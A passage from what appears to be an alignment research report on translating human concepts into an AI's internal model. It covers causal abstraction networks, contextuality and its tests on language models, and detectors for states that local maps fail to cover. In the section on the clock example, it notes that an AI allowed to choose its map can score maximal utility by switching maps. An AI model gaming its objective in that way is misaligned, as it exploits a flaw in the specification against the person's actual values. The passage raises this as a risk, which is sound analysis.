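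The problem starts with a set of high-level variables, several detailed models, and an assignment of each model's variables to high-level ones. The task is to find every joint model over the high-level variables that is consistent with all the detailed models. Schooltink and Zennaro prove that a high-level model solves this problem if

- every detailed model has a consistent embedding into it, and
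- each embedding uses all the variables of its detailed model.

Embeddings that match observations give a model that is right about observations. If they also match interventions, the model is right about those too. The theorem can be used to check a candidate solution, but it doesn't provide a way to find one.

The forest doesn't meet the second condition, because the first study's map leaves out the berry bushes. Marginalizing the berries before embedding the model avoids this problem. An AI's model would need the same treatment on a much larger scale, and the result would hold only as long as nobody intervened on the removed variables.

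Several models can pass the check. Schooltink and Zennaro give an example with X → Y in one model and Y → Z in another, where X is 1 in 60% of cases. Y is 1 in 30% of cases with X = 0 and in 60% of cases with X = 1, so X is 1 in three quarters of the cases with Y = 1. Suppose Z is 1 in half of the cases with Y = 1. Among those cases, X may make no difference to Z, or Z may be 1 in two thirds of the cases with X = 1 and in none with X = 0, since ¾ × ⅔ = ½. (The paper's formula weights the values of X by their overall frequency instead of their frequency given Y, which is incorrect.) They conjecture that only one model can pass if at least one of the embeddings constrains each causal arrow and each confounding link in the high-level model. In this example, neither embedding constrains a direct arrow from X to Z.

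They also use embeddings to pool data from two studies. They simulated 2,000 records for one and 4,000 for the other, summed the deer counts where necessary, and estimated how deer and squirrel numbers vary together. They measured the error with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when an estimate matches the true distribution.

| Data | Divergence from the true distribution |
|---|---|
| First study | 0.34 |
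| Second study | 0.77 |
| Both | 0.22 |

Pooling the two sets of records helped, as expected, since both came from the same simulated forest. For the same reason, the larger set should have given a better estimate than the smaller one, but it gave a worse one. Schooltink and Zennaro report one figure for each case and no repeated runs, so the size of the gain from pooling is uncertain.

Their other use of pooled data is riskier. Neither study records both hunters and predators. To estimate how the two vary together, they fill in each record's missing values from the two most similar records. This treats hunters and predators as unrelated among forests with the same numbers of deer and squirrels. In the simulation the two are unrelated overall, but both reduce the number of deer. So if a forest has few deer and few hunters, it probably has many predators, and the filled-in values don't reflect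 this.

Filling in a missing value from a matching record can create a false link. Suppose hunters and predators reduce the number of deer equally, and their numbers vary independently and by the same amount. If each record takes its number of predators from another record with the same number of deer, the numbers of hunters and filled-in predators will have a correlation of 0.5, though the true correlation is 0. An atlas filled in this way would look complete but contain a relation that neither the person's concepts nor the AI's model supports.

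### Networks of causal abstractions

D'Acunto, Di Lorenzo and Barbarossa (2025), in *Networks of Causal Abstractions*, join many models at once. In one of their examples, several teams of neuroscientists divide the brain into different sets of regions. In a causal abstraction network, each node is one model, represented by a probability distribution over its variables. An edge connects two models if the coarser one is an abstraction of the finer one.

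Each edge has a matrix V that converts values of the coarser model into values of the finer one. Its transpose, Vᵀ, converts fine values into coarse ones. Each coarse variable is a weighted sum of a separate group of fine variables. The network is consistent if converting from coarse to fine and back always returns the starting values, which requires VᵀV = I (the identity matrix) on every edge.

For the two pumps with the valve open, map A becomes

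W = (X1 + X2)/√2

The √2 only changes the unit, so that the round trip works. Translating back gives X1 = X2 = W/√2, which splits the supply equally between the pumps, so the settings (2, 0) come back as (1, 1). A round trip that starts from the AI's model can therefore lose how the supply was split, while one that starts from the person's model loses nothing.

A global section assigns a distribution to every node so that, on every edge, translating the coarser distribution gives exactly the finer one. This is stricter than abstraction. If the two pumps run independently, W is always exactly right, but translating W back gives pumps that always run at the same level, so these distributions do not form a global section. D'Acunto and colleagues note that every edge of a network can be a perfect abstraction without the whole being a global section.

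To find out whether one exists, write xᵢ for the list of values of model i's variables. Every edge between a finer model i and a coarser model j adds the equation

xᵢ = Vᵢⱼ xⱼ

A consistent, connected network has a global section if and only if these equations have a nonzero solution. The paper states this as a condition on the kernel of a matrix called the connection Laplacian. The kernel is the set of solutions to these equations. The number of independent solutions is at most h, the number of variables in the coarsest model. It equals h only if one can reach every model from the coarsest one by moving to a finer model at each step.

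In the paper's worked example, a three-variable model has two different abstractions with two variables each, and no edge joins the abstractions. Translating from either abstraction gives values on a plane in three dimensions. The two planes meet in a line, so there is one independent solution, although the coarsest models have two variables each.

Networks can also move towards agreement if, at each step, every model blends its own distribution with the translated distributions of its neighbours. D'Acunto and colleagues prove that the distributions converge to a global section if one exists and every model keeps some weight on its own distribution. In the example, the three models reached agreement after 100 steps, but each model's distribution then varied along only a single line because it had lost the variation that the others couldn't match.

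*The Relativity of Causal Knowledge* (D'Acunto and Battiloro, 2025) introduced this way of joining causal models. In its more general version, the two models on an edge are each translated into a shared space. Some of each model's content is lost in that translation, so translating back may not recover the original. The information that can pass from one model to a distant one also depends on the path through the network.

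### The trading system with five agents

D'Acunto and colleagues tested their method on five simulated trading agents. The data are daily returns on American shares, grouped into 5 broad sectors or into 10 narrower industries. The coarsest agent invests only in the 5 sectors. Its model is a mixture of three scenarios, with causal links learned from a bad year (2022, weight 0.3), a mixed year (2023, weight 0.6) and a good year (2020, weight 0.1). The other four agents invest in combinations of sectors and industries.

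The researchers generated the other agents' distributions by translating the coarsest agent's distribution along the network's edges, so the data were a global section by construction. They then hid the network and tried to recover it, given which industries belong to which sector. The algorithm found every edge and matched the scenarios correctly, but its weights differed slightly from the true ones.

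Those slight differences visibly changed the portfolios the agents chose. With the true maps, one agent put 35% of its money into three industries in one sector, in equal shares, and 65% into three industries in another. With the learned maps, it put almost the same amounts into each sector but chose only one industry in each. The translation had made the industries within a sector exact copies of one another, so a tiny error in the weights made one look safer than the rest.

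D'Acunto and colleagues consider the difference superficial, which is fair at the level of sectors. But real industries aren't identical, so anyone who wants to spread risk would prefer the first portfolio. When an AI optimizes through a learned map, a small error in the map can lead to a large difference in its actions, in details that the coarser model doesn't represent.

In a larger test with ten models, the method never found an abstraction where none existed, though it missed some real ones when run from fewer starting points. In another test, it had to summarize six variables as two without being given the true groups, so the researchers tried every possible grouping. Only the right grouping consistently brought the mismatch below 0.0001, and when no true abstraction existed, no grouping got below 0.1. This is encouraging for cases where we don't know which internal variables belong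 to a human concept, but the number of ways to form two labelled groups grows quickly, from 62 for six variables to over a billion for 30.

### A person and an AI in one network

D'Acunto and colleagues define an agent as any natural or artificial entity that can interact with an environment, so a person could in principle be a node. Their experiments use only simulated agents, and the network would need several changes to connect a person with an AI.

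**Regions.** An edge's matrix is supposed to be correct everywhere. If map A and map B were both edges from the two pumps to a person's concept of supply, the translation from A would require both pumps to be at the same level, and the translation from B would require pump 2 to be off. Only zero supply meets both conditions, so the two maps have no global section in such a network, even though they join easily once each has its region. Mixture models switch between causal models according to a hidden context, but the same matrix applies to every component, so the translation can't change with the valve. The matrices also can't express the joined map, because it multiplies S by X2 and they allow only weighted sums.

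**One-way agreement.** In a global section, no model varies in more independent directions than the coarsest model has variables. If the person's model had ten variables and the AI's had a thousand, the AI's states could vary in at most ten directions. The AI's model would then contain nothing that the person's concepts couldn't express, and there would be little point in consulting it. If each edge only has to be an abstraction, the AI keeps its extra knowledge. Blending has a similar drawback because it would change both models, including the one in which the person states her values. Giving her model a large weight on its own distribution would slow the change to it, but then most of the change would be to the AI's model.

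The learning method needs only the distribution for each node and a list of which fine variables belong to each coarse one, so researchers can use it without causal graphs or data from interventions. But two distributions can match even when the models predict different results of an action, as with map A and the operator's logbook. Researchers would still have to test each edge by intervening.

A quick check can rule out some edges before any learning. The variance of a single human variable must lie between the smallest and largest variances among weighted sums of the AI's variables whose squared weights add up to 1. Measuring the human variable in half-units multiplies its variance by four, so the check is meaningful only once the units are fixed.

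We can get the AI's distribution by running the AI, but we can't read off a person's. D'Acunto and colleagues come close to this problem with an imagined example of five investors who split their money equally among everything they can buy. They look for the market outlook that would make these portfolios score best, and the answer depends on how much the investors are assumed to dislike risk. The outlook is mostly the good year if the investors hardly mind risk, but almost entirely the mixed year if they mind it more. The same behaviour fits different pictures of the world, depending on the values assumed. If the beliefs and values at the person's node are both inferred from her choices, an error in one can hide an error in the other, so she would have to answer questions about what she expects separately from questions about what she wants.

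## When local maps agree but no global map exists

The two waterworks maps could be joined because they agreed on the supply wherever both were right. Sometimes every local map is right in its own region and every overlap has a translation, but no global map matches them all. This can happen only when the regions, or groups of concepts, form a loop.

### A ring of three regions

A clock has one hand that can point to any of the twelve hours, so the low-level model has 12 states. A person calls some directions "forward" and the rest "backward". Her concept follows two rules. Turning the hand by one hour doesn't change the label, and turning it halfway round reverses the label. Each of three local maps follows both rules as long as the hand stays in that map's region.

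| Map | Forward | Backward |
|---|---|---|
| P | 12, 1, 2 | 6, 7, 8 |
| Q | 2, 3, 4 | 8, 9, 10 |
| R | 4, 5, 6 | 10, 11, 12 |

P and Q overlap at 2 and 8 o'clock, where they give the same answers. Q and R overlap at 4 and 10, where they also agree. R and P overlap at 12 and 6, where they give opposite answers. So each overlap has a perfect translation, and in order around the ring the translations are "same", "same" and "swapped".

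We can try to build a global map by reversing the labels of any local map, since R may simply have swapped the two words. But each local map is part of two overlaps, and reversing its labels changes both. One overlap is swapped at the start, so after any reversals the number of swapped overlaps is still one or three, and a global map needs zero. The person's own rules lead to the same conclusion. Under those rules, a one-hour turn makes no difference to the answer and a half turn reverses it, but six one-hour turns make a half turn.

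This could not happen if even one hour belonged to all three regions. Translating that hour's label from P to Q, from Q to R and back to P would have to turn it into its opposite, but P gives the hour only one label. The problem also cannot arise when the regions overlap in a line or a tree, because we can start with one map and adjust the labels in each neighbouring region in turn.

In *Contextuality*, Abramsky (2020) finds the same equations in a three-sentence version of the liar paradox. The first sentence states that the second is true, the second that the third is true, and the third that the first is false. Any two of these can hold together, but not all three. He compares a four-step ring of this kind to a Möbius strip, a band with a half twist on which a mark carried once around comes back on the other side.

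We can always cut the ring to get a single map. If we remove 12 and 6 o'clock from R's region, the local maps join into one that labels 12 through 5 forward and 6 through 11 backward. This map is a well-defined function on all twelve states, but moving one step from 5 to 6 now reverses the answer. The cut can go anywhere on the dial, and the person would have to say where it bothers her least.

### Three concepts that appear two at a time

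The loop can also run through concepts. Suppose we can read the yes-or-no concepts A and B from an AI's model in one kind of situation, B and C in another, and C and A in a third, but never all three together. In every situation, the two concepts always have opposite answers, and each is "yes" half the time. The local descriptions agree on every concept they share. For example, A is "yes" half the time whether we read it with B or with C.

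For a global description, we need a joint distribution, which gives a probability to each of the eight possible sets of answers. If all three answers are alike, no pair differs. In the other six cases one answer is the odd one out, and exactly two pairs differ. Three pairs never differ at once, so every joint distribution satisfies

P(A≠B) + P(B≠C) + P(C≠A) ≤ 2

The local data give 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, so no joint distribution fits them. The three coins in the previous section had the opposite problem, because many joint distributions fitted the two studies.

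This pattern comes from a story that the mathematician Ernst Specker published in 1960. *Specker's Parable of the Over-protective Seer* (Liang, Spekkens and Wiseman, 2010) retells it. A seer shows each of his daughter's suitors three closed boxes and asks which ones hold a gem. At least two boxes must get the same prediction, and the seer tells the suitor to open two that do. Each time, one holds a gem and the other is empty. With ordinary boxes, a suitor who guessed would be right about both one time in four. Finally, the daughter opens two boxes for which a suitor she likes made different predictions. Both predictions are right, and she marries him. When she then tries the third box, it won't open.

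Physicists call such data contextual, which Abramsky defines in short as "locally consistent, but globally inconsistent". In this literature, a context is a group of variables that one can observe together. Elsewhere in this report, a context is a fixed setting of some variables, so we will call the physicists' version a group. The two are related because a setting such as "the valve is open" can determine which concepts we can read from an AI's model.

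The second example has the same pattern as the clock once we swap "yes" and "no" for B: A matches B, B matches C, and C is the opposite of A. Lo, Sadrzadeh and Mansfield (2024), in *Quantum-Like Contextuality in Large Language Models*, show that, apart from such relabelling, this is the only pattern for three yes/no variables taken in pairs that no set of answers can satisfy. But the clock hand always has a definite position, and each map is an ordinary function of it. It is less clear whether an AI's state could produce the second pattern, and that depends on how each concept relates to the state.

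### The sheaf framework and its three strengths

The general theory comes from Abramsky and Brandenburger (2011), in *The Sheaf-Theoretic Structure Of Non-Locality and Contextuality*, who developed it for experiments in quantum physics. Reading their variables as human concepts and their experiments as ways of querying an AI's model extends their work. Their description of an experiment has four parts:

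- a set of variables;
- a set of possible outcomes for each variable;
- a list of groups, where each group contains variables that one can observe together;
- a probability distribution over joint outcomes for each group.

The distributions are compatible if every two groups have the same probabilities for the variables they share. A global section is a single distribution over all the variables that reproduces each group's distribution when we marginalize the rest. If none exists, the data are contextual. Definite values that agree on shared variables always combine into one global assignment, just as maps that agree on their overlaps do, so compatible data can be contextual only when they consist of probabilities or sets of possible values.

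The local pieces need not come from physics. *Connecting Quantum Contextuality and Nonlocality* (Sheng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) uses the Penrose triangle, a drawing of three bars that no solid object could match. Each corner shows which of two bars looks closer to the viewer: B is closer than A, C is closer than B, and A is closer than C. Each comparison makes sense on its own, but no ordering of the three bars satisfies all of them.

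Abramsky and Brandenburger distinguish three strengths of contextuality, which they illustrate with results from quantum physics. The three concepts above can show all three strengths if we vary how often each pair differs while keeping each concept at "yes" half the time.

| P(A≠B) | P(B≠C) | P(C≠A) | Sum | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 2.4 | Probabilistic |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 2.5 | Possibilistic |
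| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | Strong |

In the first row, every combination of answers can occur, and only the frequencies rule out a joint distribution. In the second row, knowing which combinations are possible is enough to rule one out. A and B sometimes differ, but C must differ from both, so in those cases C has no possible answer. When A and B agree, C can take the opposite answer, so some complete sets of answers remain. In the third row, no complete set of answers is possible. Strong contextuality implies the possibilistic kind, which implies the probabilistic kind, but the reverse implications don't hold.

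The evidence needed to check maps against records depends on the strength. The first row requires frequencies accurate enough to be sure that the sum is above 2. The other two depend on certain combinations never occurring, which a finite set of records can support but not prove.

### Arrangements that always permit a joint distribution

Vorob'ev's theorem, which grew out of game theory, gives a necessary and sufficient condition on the groups of variables for every compatible set of distributions over them to have a joint distribution (Abramsky, 2014, *Contextual Semantics*). Database researchers call the same condition acyclicity and use it to tell when separate tables with shared columns fit together safely.

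We can test it by repeating two steps until neither applies:

1. Remove any variable that occurs in only one group.
2. Remove any group that lies entirely inside another.

The arrangement is acyclic if this procedure removes all the variables. With the groups {A, B} and {B, C}, the first step removes A and C. This leaves two identical groups containing only B, so we remove one group and then B. A joint distribution therefore always exists, and we can build one as for the chain in the previous section, by linking A and C only through B. With {A, B}, {B, C} and {C, A}, each variable occurs in two groups and no group lies inside another, so the procedure can't remove anything. Adding the group {A, B, C} makes the arrangement acyclic again, since the three pairs lie inside it. A ring of four pairs, the arrangement used in famous quantum physics experiments, is not acyclic.

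A cyclic arrangement makes it possible, but not certain, that no joint distribution fits all the pairs. If A, B and C were independent fair coins, for example, the three pairs would have a joint distribution. So someone mapping concepts can keep the groups free of loops, find situations in which all the concepts on a loop can be read together, or check the numbers for each loop. Avoiding loops takes the least work, but, as the three coins showed, it can leave open which joint distribution is true.

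### When each concept is one function of the AI's state

Suppose each human concept is one fixed function of the AI's state and has a value in every state. Write these functions as f_A, f_B and f_C. Any probability distribution over states then gives a joint distribution for free:

P(a, b, c) = probability of the states s with f_A(s) = a, f_B(s) = b and f_C(s) = c

Each state gives one of the eight sets of answers and so has at most two differing pairs, which means the average number of differing pairs cannot exceed 2. Liang and colleagues prove more generally that a joint distribution exists for a physical system if every measurement has a definite outcome that doesn't depend on which other measurements are made with it.

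How could an AI produce the three opposite pairs, then? One fair coin s is enough if the concept A switches features.

| Concepts read together | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | s | not s | |
| B and C | | not s | s |
| C and A | not s | | s |

Each pair is always opposite, and each concept is "yes" half the time. B and C each have one feature throughout, but "A" stands for s when read with B and for its opposite when read with C. This is the hidden mechanism that Liang and colleagues mention, in which the seer moves the gems from under the table. They set it aside because the story is about boxes that behave this way without tricks, but in an AI such a mechanism is the likely explanation.

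Abramsky stresses that the argument requires the source of the values to be independent of the choice of what to observe, since otherwise any data can arise. Suppose the boxes are ordinary, but we look at boxes A and B only when exactly one of them is full, and treat the other pairs likewise. Every pair will be opposite, although no box ever changes its contents. Regions of validity can easily break the independence condition by accident, because each region selects its own states. So unless each set of records comes from the same mix of states, an obstruction does not show that one human word has different features in different contexts.

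A researcher can check this in a neural network by saving the network's state, applying all three maps to it, and seeing what each returns. She couldn't do this in quantum physics, because some measurements can't be made together. Abramsky argues that this restriction keeps contextual data from contradicting anything we observe. Randomness in the AI doesn't change the argument, since the random numbers a program draws count as part of its state. So a network on an ordinary computer can look contextual from outside, but its full state always has a single joint description.

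A word often corresponds to more than one feature, and this usually causes no problem. In the waterworks, "supply" meant X1 + X2 with the valve open and X1 with it shut, and the two maps still joined. Local maps that agree can fail to form a global map only if there is also a loop.

### Counting them as different variables

One reply is that the puzzle arises from giving two things the same name. The psychologist Ehtibar Dzhafarov and his colleagues start from this idea in a framework called contextuality-by-default. As Lo and colleagues describe it, each question has a separate random variable for each group it is asked in. So "A when read with B" and "A when read with C" are two variables, and the three pairs contain six variables instead of three. These six variables always have a joint distribution, because no two pairs share a variable.

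The framework then asks whether the two versions of each question could be as alike as their separate frequencies allow. To answer this for a ring of n yes/no questions, count "yes" as +1 and "no" as −1, and take the average product for each pair. Then give each average a plus or minus sign, with an odd number of minus signs, so that the total is as large as possible. The system is contextual if

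total − Δ − (n − 2) > 0

where Δ adds up how much each question's average answer changes between its two groups. For the three opposite pairs, the averages are all −1, so the largest total is 3. Δ is 0 because the frequencies never change, and the result is 3 − 0 − 1 = 2. The system is still contextual.

We can also work out how far the words must split. With three opposite pairs, at least one of the three words must have different values in its two versions, in every single case. In the coin example that word was always A. More generally, if we add up how often each word's two versions differ, the total is at least

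P(A≠B) + P(B≠C) + P(C≠A) − 2

In the table of strengths, this is 0.4 for the first row and 1 for the last. When the sum is just above 2, the words hardly need to split, so a weak obstruction may reflect a feature that shifts slightly rather than two separate concepts.

Dzhafarov's approach is right about the AI's model. If two features behave differently, a global map should contain both. But the person expresses her values only in terms of "A", and giving the features separate names doesn't tell us which one she cares about. Suppose A is "the patient has agreed", and it corresponds to a signature in one ward and a nod in another. Someone has to ask the person whether she counts a nod without a signature as agreement.

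### Tests on language models

Researchers have looked for contextuality in language models, and several report finding it. Lo and colleagues tested BERT, an older language model that fills in missing words, with sentences built on the same ring as the clock:

- One of them is red and the same one is round.
- One of them is round and the same one is sweet.
- One of them is sweet and the other one is red.

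Lo and colleagues used nouns and adjectives from the Simple English Wikipedia to build 51,966,480 sets of sentences. Each set begins by naming two things, such as an apple and a strawberry, and BERT gives a probability for which one a sentence refers to. These probabilities change from sentence to sentence, so the groups of sentences disagree where they overlap, and the basic definition of contextuality doesn't apply. Lo and colleagues therefore used two criteria that allow for such changes. Under a corrected version of the sheaf criterion, 0.148% of the sets were contextual, compared with 71.1% under contextuality-by-default.

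Neither figure measures much about BERT. The words "the same one" and "the other one" fix the pattern of agreement, so the researchers built the contradiction into the sentences, and BERT determined only how far the probabilities favored one noun over the other. For these sentences, the sheaf criterion is in effect met when BERT gave both nouns a probability between about 42% and 58% in all three sentences. The other criterion is so loose that it counted the pair "dwarf" and "bass", although BERT gave one of these nouns a probability of about 99% in at least one sentence. BERT also processed each sentence separately, so it was in a different state each time.

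Later studies use the CHSH test, which physicists devised for a ring of four pairs. Two observers each have two settings, A or A′ and B or B′, and each outcome is +1 or −1. Writing E for the average product of two outcomes,

S = E(A, B) − E(A, B′) + E(A′, B) + E(A′, B′)

If all four outcomes have definite values, the sum for one case is A(B − B′) + A′(B + B′). One bracket is always 0 and the other is 2 or −2, so S lies between −2 and 2.

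In *The production of meaning in the processing of natural language*, Agostino, Le Thien and colleagues (2026) gave sentences with two ambiguous words, such as "bank" and "bat", to separate copies of a language model and varied the persona in each copy's prompt, such as "You are a bus driver". They ran about 32,700 trials on 32 models. The CHSH statistic S was above 2 or below −2 in 577 of 1,621 combinations of model, words and sampling settings. They conclude that no assignment of fixed meanings to a model's internal states can reproduce the results.

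A single function from a model's internal states to meanings can give one reading of "bank" when the model plays a bus driver and another when it plays a surgeon, because a persona in the prompt changes the internal state. Sienicki (2026) makes this objection to *Identifying Quantum Structure in AI Language* (2025), which reported S = 4 on a test of the CHSH inequality and took it as a sign of strong entanglement. He points out that 4 is above even the quantum limit of 2√2, about 2.83, but he would accept the result as evidence that the model's answers depend strongly on context. *Identifying Quantum Structure in AI Language* treats a violation of the inequality as proof that ordinary probability theory doesn't apply. But *On the applicability of Kolmogorov's theory of probability* (2026) constructs an example within ordinary probability theory that reaches the largest possible value, by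 letting the random behaviour of the detectors depend on their settings.

Agostino and colleagues meet one of Sienicki's demands by using isolated copies of the model, but this makes values of S above 2 harder to explain as contextuality. If each trial gives one fixed reading per copy, and S uses the four readings from the same trial, S cannot exceed 2. If each of the four averages comes from its own ten runs, chance alone could push S above 2. For averages of about one half, the standard error of S would be about 0.5, and the spread of S that they report for individual models is between 0.22 and 0.64. The values for every model also cluster near 2, where chance would push many estimates over the limit. *A quantum semantic framework for natural language processing* (2025), an earlier paper with the same protocol, warns that the direct influence of context might produce the excess.

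These tests do support the claim that a model's reading of a word changes with the persona and the wording around it, so a feature found for "bank" under one prompt may not represent the word under another. A more direct test would locate a concept using one kind of prompt, then run interchange interventions at that location on other kinds. If interchange intervention accuracy stays high across all of them, the word has one feature, and if it collapses, the word has more than one.

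### Values that survive an obstruction

Some values remain well defined even when the concepts behind them can't be combined into a single map. In the three-box example, suppose a person's utility is a sum of terms, each involving only boxes that can be opened together. We can calculate each term's expected value from its own pair and add the results. A prize of 1 for each pair in which exactly one box is full has an expected total of 3, although no single arrangement of gems could pay more than 2. The total therefore combines three separate situations and doesn't show what any one state could pay. A prize for having exactly two full boxes has no expected value, because calculating one requires a joint distribution over all three boxes, which doesn't exist here.

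In the clock example, suppose the person assigns one utility to "forward" and another to "backward" under map P. Translating to Q and R keeps each utility attached to the same word, but translating from R back to P swaps the words, so each word gets the other's utility. The two assignments under P agree only if the utilities are equal. If "forward" is worth 1 and "backward" 0, the hand at 12 o'clock is worth 1 under P and 0 under R. An AI that is allowed to choose its map can then get a utility of 1 at both 12 and 6 by using P for one and R for the other.

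This rules out any preference for "forward" itself, but not every value that uses the word. Suppose the clock has another hand that always points either the same way as the first or exactly opposite, which makes 24 states. The person wants the two hands to point the same way. Each map can express this as "both forward or both backward", and swapping the two words leaves it unchanged. All three maps therefore give the same utility wherever they overlap, and the utility is defined in all 24 states. Many human values have this form. For example, people care much more that everyone drives on the same side of the road than about which side it is.

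In general, a utility is globally defined if it stays the same under the translations around every loop. If it changes only slightly, the resulting disagreement is small. For example, if the person also assigns a utility of 0.01 to the first hand pointing forward, P and R disagree by 0.01 when that hand is at 12 or 6 and agree everywhere else.

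## Detecting states that no map covers

Local maps can join without obstruction and still leave out states that an AI could reach. In the waterworks, maps A and B cover all 18 states of the pumps and the valve, but neither covers a burst main. Their formulas still return a value for the supply in states they don't cover, so a system that relies on them needs a separate way to detect when they no longer apply.

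### Unfamiliar, uncovered and undecided states

A state is unfamiliar if it is unlike the data used to train the AI or the map. It is uncovered if it lies outside the map's region of validity. It is undecided if the person's concept doesn't determine an answer there, even when she knows all the facts. A burst main may well be all three, which makes the conditions easy to confuse, but each can occur without the others.

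Suppose a clinic uses a map that counts a patient as happy if she is smiling. Two of the cases below come from *Reward splintering for AI design*, a post that treats happiness as a label for features that usually occur together.

- A patient comes in wearing a carnival costume unlike anything in the training pictures, and she is smiling because she is happy. Her state is unfamiliar, but the map is right and nobody doubts that the word applies.
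- Another patient's face muscles are frozen. The clinic treats such patients every week, so the training data include many of them. They can certainly be happy, but the map always counts them as unhappy, so their state is uncovered.
- A third patient can no longer form new memories. The clinic has many such patients too, and their smiles follow their moods as other people's do. Whether they have the kind of happiness that people value is, according to the post, a judgement call, so their state is undecided.

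The experiments on language models contain a real example of familiar states that the map doesn't cover. In the entity-binding task, questions about the first and middle statements came from the same template, but the map mostly failed on questions about the middle ones.

In *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), an interview on the AXRP podcast, the AI safety researcher defines model splintering as the breakdown of the features or concepts on which someone built their goals. His example is the ether, the medium that physicists once thought carried light. When they gave up the ether, some of the physics based on it still held, and they had to carry the old results over into a new framework. So a map can still make good predictions even when its concept refers to nothing.

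The conditions also need different responses. If a state is unfamiliar, someone should test the map there before using it. If it is uncovered, they need another map. If it is undecided, more facts won't settle it, because the person has to decide what her concept should mean there.

### Predicting membership and comparing maps

The classifier that Li and colleagues trained to sort inputs into buckets can also serve as a detector, but it needs examples of inputs where the map failed as well as inputs where it worked. From such examples, it could learn that map A fails when the valve is shut and pump 2 is running.

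The classifier has to assign every input to one of the buckets it knows. If the main bursts while the valve is open, the classifier will put the new state in the bucket where map A works, because the burst doesn't affect the pumps or the valve. Li and colleagues also kept only inputs that the network answered correctly. That excluded almost nothing in their logic task, where the network was right 99.7% of the time. In a model of the world, though, the same filter would leave the classifier without examples of states the AI is mistaken about.

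Comparing two maps that are both supposed to cover a state requires no examples of failure. If they disagree, at least one is outside its region. But agreement is weak evidence that both maps cover the state, especially for a yes-or-no concept, because two wrong maps always give the same answer. Suppose that outside their regions each map is wrong with probability e, independently of the other. Then they disagree with probability 2e(1 − e) and are both wrong with probability e². If e is 0.5, they disagree in half of the uncovered states and are both wrong in a quarter. If e is 0.9, they disagree in 18% and are both wrong in 81%. Above 0.5, the test detects fewer uncovered states as e rises.

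Comparing maps detects uncovered states better when the concept has more values. If a concept has five possible values and wrong answers are spread evenly over the four incorrect ones, two wrong maps agree a quarter of the time. In practice they will probably agree more often, because maps built from the same data or the same layer of a network tend to make the same mistakes.

### States with the same label that behave differently

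A valid map has to be right about every low-level state that it translates to the same human value. That suggests a test:

1. Choose a value of the human variable, such as a supply of 3.
2. Pick at random a low-level state that the map translates to that value.
3. Scramble the low-level variables that the map ignores.
4. Run the low-level model, translate the result, and compare it with what the high-level model predicts.

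Step 3 is essential for map A because the map passes every time if the valve stays open throughout. If each supply from 0 to 4 is equally likely and the valve is open or shut at random, the map fails in about 32% of draws, so eight draws have a 95% chance of including at least one failure.

*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* turns this test into a score called the causal abstraction error, the average mismatch over many draws. The researchers compared it with more than thirty other measures on ten simulated systems, including a gas, a population of predators and prey, a gene network and the MOS 6502 processor. Each system had an accepted high-level explanation and at least one deliberately broken version.

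They also built six small cases in which the broken version either looked the same as the valid one in ordinary data or failed only under particular interventions. They scored both versions 100 times with each measure and checked whether the scores differed significantly.

| Measure | Cases detected, out of six |
|---|---|
| Causal abstraction error | 6 |
| The same, without scrambling the ignored variables | 4 |
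| Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) | 2 |

No measure based on ordinary data, responses to inputs or information content worked consistently. Scrambling was decisive in two cases, one with a hidden common cause and one where an ignored variable affected the result. In the first case, scrambling raised the score from near 0 to near 1.

Only two of the ten main systems, the logic circuit and the gene network, had any ignored variables, so the case for scrambling rests on those two and the small cases. The researchers also had a valid version of every explanation to compare with the broken one, whereas someone testing a single map has only one score and must decide whether it is too high. The researchers counted scores up to 0.10 as valid and scores of 0.15 or more as invalid, but those limits came from the same benchmark.

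Scrambling can also raise false alarms by pushing a system into states that it never enters by itself. In the small case about unreachable states, for example, scrambling sometimes made the valid explanation look wrong. Whether such an alarm is really false depends on what the AI can do, since a planner may be able to reach states that never occur in normal operation.

Scores based on about 30 interventions were enough for most systems, but rare errors take longer to find. To measure this, the researchers compiled a program that ranks the numbers in a list into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind language models. They paired it with an explanation that was wrong only when the first number in the list was the smallest. For a list of ℓ numbers, that happens with probability 1/ℓ, and the number of tests needed grew in proportion to ℓ. In general, if a map fails on a fraction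 p of inputs, the number of random tests that gives a 95% chance of seeing a failure is

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

If a map fails on 1% of inputs, 299 tests on randomly drawn inputs give a 95% chance of finding at least one failure. This number doesn't depend on the size of the network, although each test takes more compute on a larger network.

The test can check a plan before an AI carries it out. Suppose the plan leads to a state that the map labels "comfortable". Someone can sample other states with that label and see whether they respond the same way to later events. A patient at ease will answer when asked whether they agree to a treatment, but a sedated patient won't, so the label covers states that behave differently. But the comparison uses only variables in the person's model, so it will miss this difference if the model has no variable for how patients respond.

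### Distance from recorded activations

Another kind of detector compares a network's internal activations on a new input with its activations on inputs where someone has already checked the map. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance, which counts standard deviations from the average and takes correlations into account:

distance² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the new activation vector, μ is the average of the recorded vectors, and Σ is their covariance matrix, which describes how their components vary together.

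Suppose two of these numbers each have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The points (1, 1) and (1, −1) are equally ordinary when each number is considered separately. But the first has a Mahalanobis distance of about 1.0 and the second about 4.5, because the two numbers usually rise and fall together.

This detector needs no examples of failure, but it measures whether a state is unfamiliar, and a map may still cover an unfamiliar state. In the clinic, it would flag the patient in the costume but not the patients with frozen faces. The small cases in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* point to the same weakness, since no comparison with ordinary data can distinguish a broken explanation from a valid one when the two look identical in that data.

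The measure also needs a lot of data. A layer of GPT-2 small has 768 numbers, and the activations from 512 inputs can vary in at most 511 directions around their average, so the covariance matrix has no inverse. One solution is to measure distance only in the part of the layer that the map reads, but this hides the variables that the map ignores, just as a distance based only on W = X1 + X2 would hide the valve.

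Activations are more useful when researchers combine them with swap results. In the 2026 entity-binding experiment by Li and colleagues, the classifier based on internal features found a more reliable region than the one based on the statement's position. The internal-feature classifier had learned from failed swaps as well as normal activations.

### Measuring when features come apart

*Reward splintering for AI design* proposes an alarm for cases where past data no longer determine what to aim for. Its example is an AI that people rate after each conversation by clicking "happy" or "disappointed". In the AI's records, people who click "happy" also smile, so a reward for clicks and a reward for smiles fit the data almost equally well. The choice between them starts to matter when clicks and smiles stop going together, as when smiling people leave before the survey or bored people click at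 random.

Each candidate reward r gets a weight

f(r) = exp(−d(r, R) − c(r))

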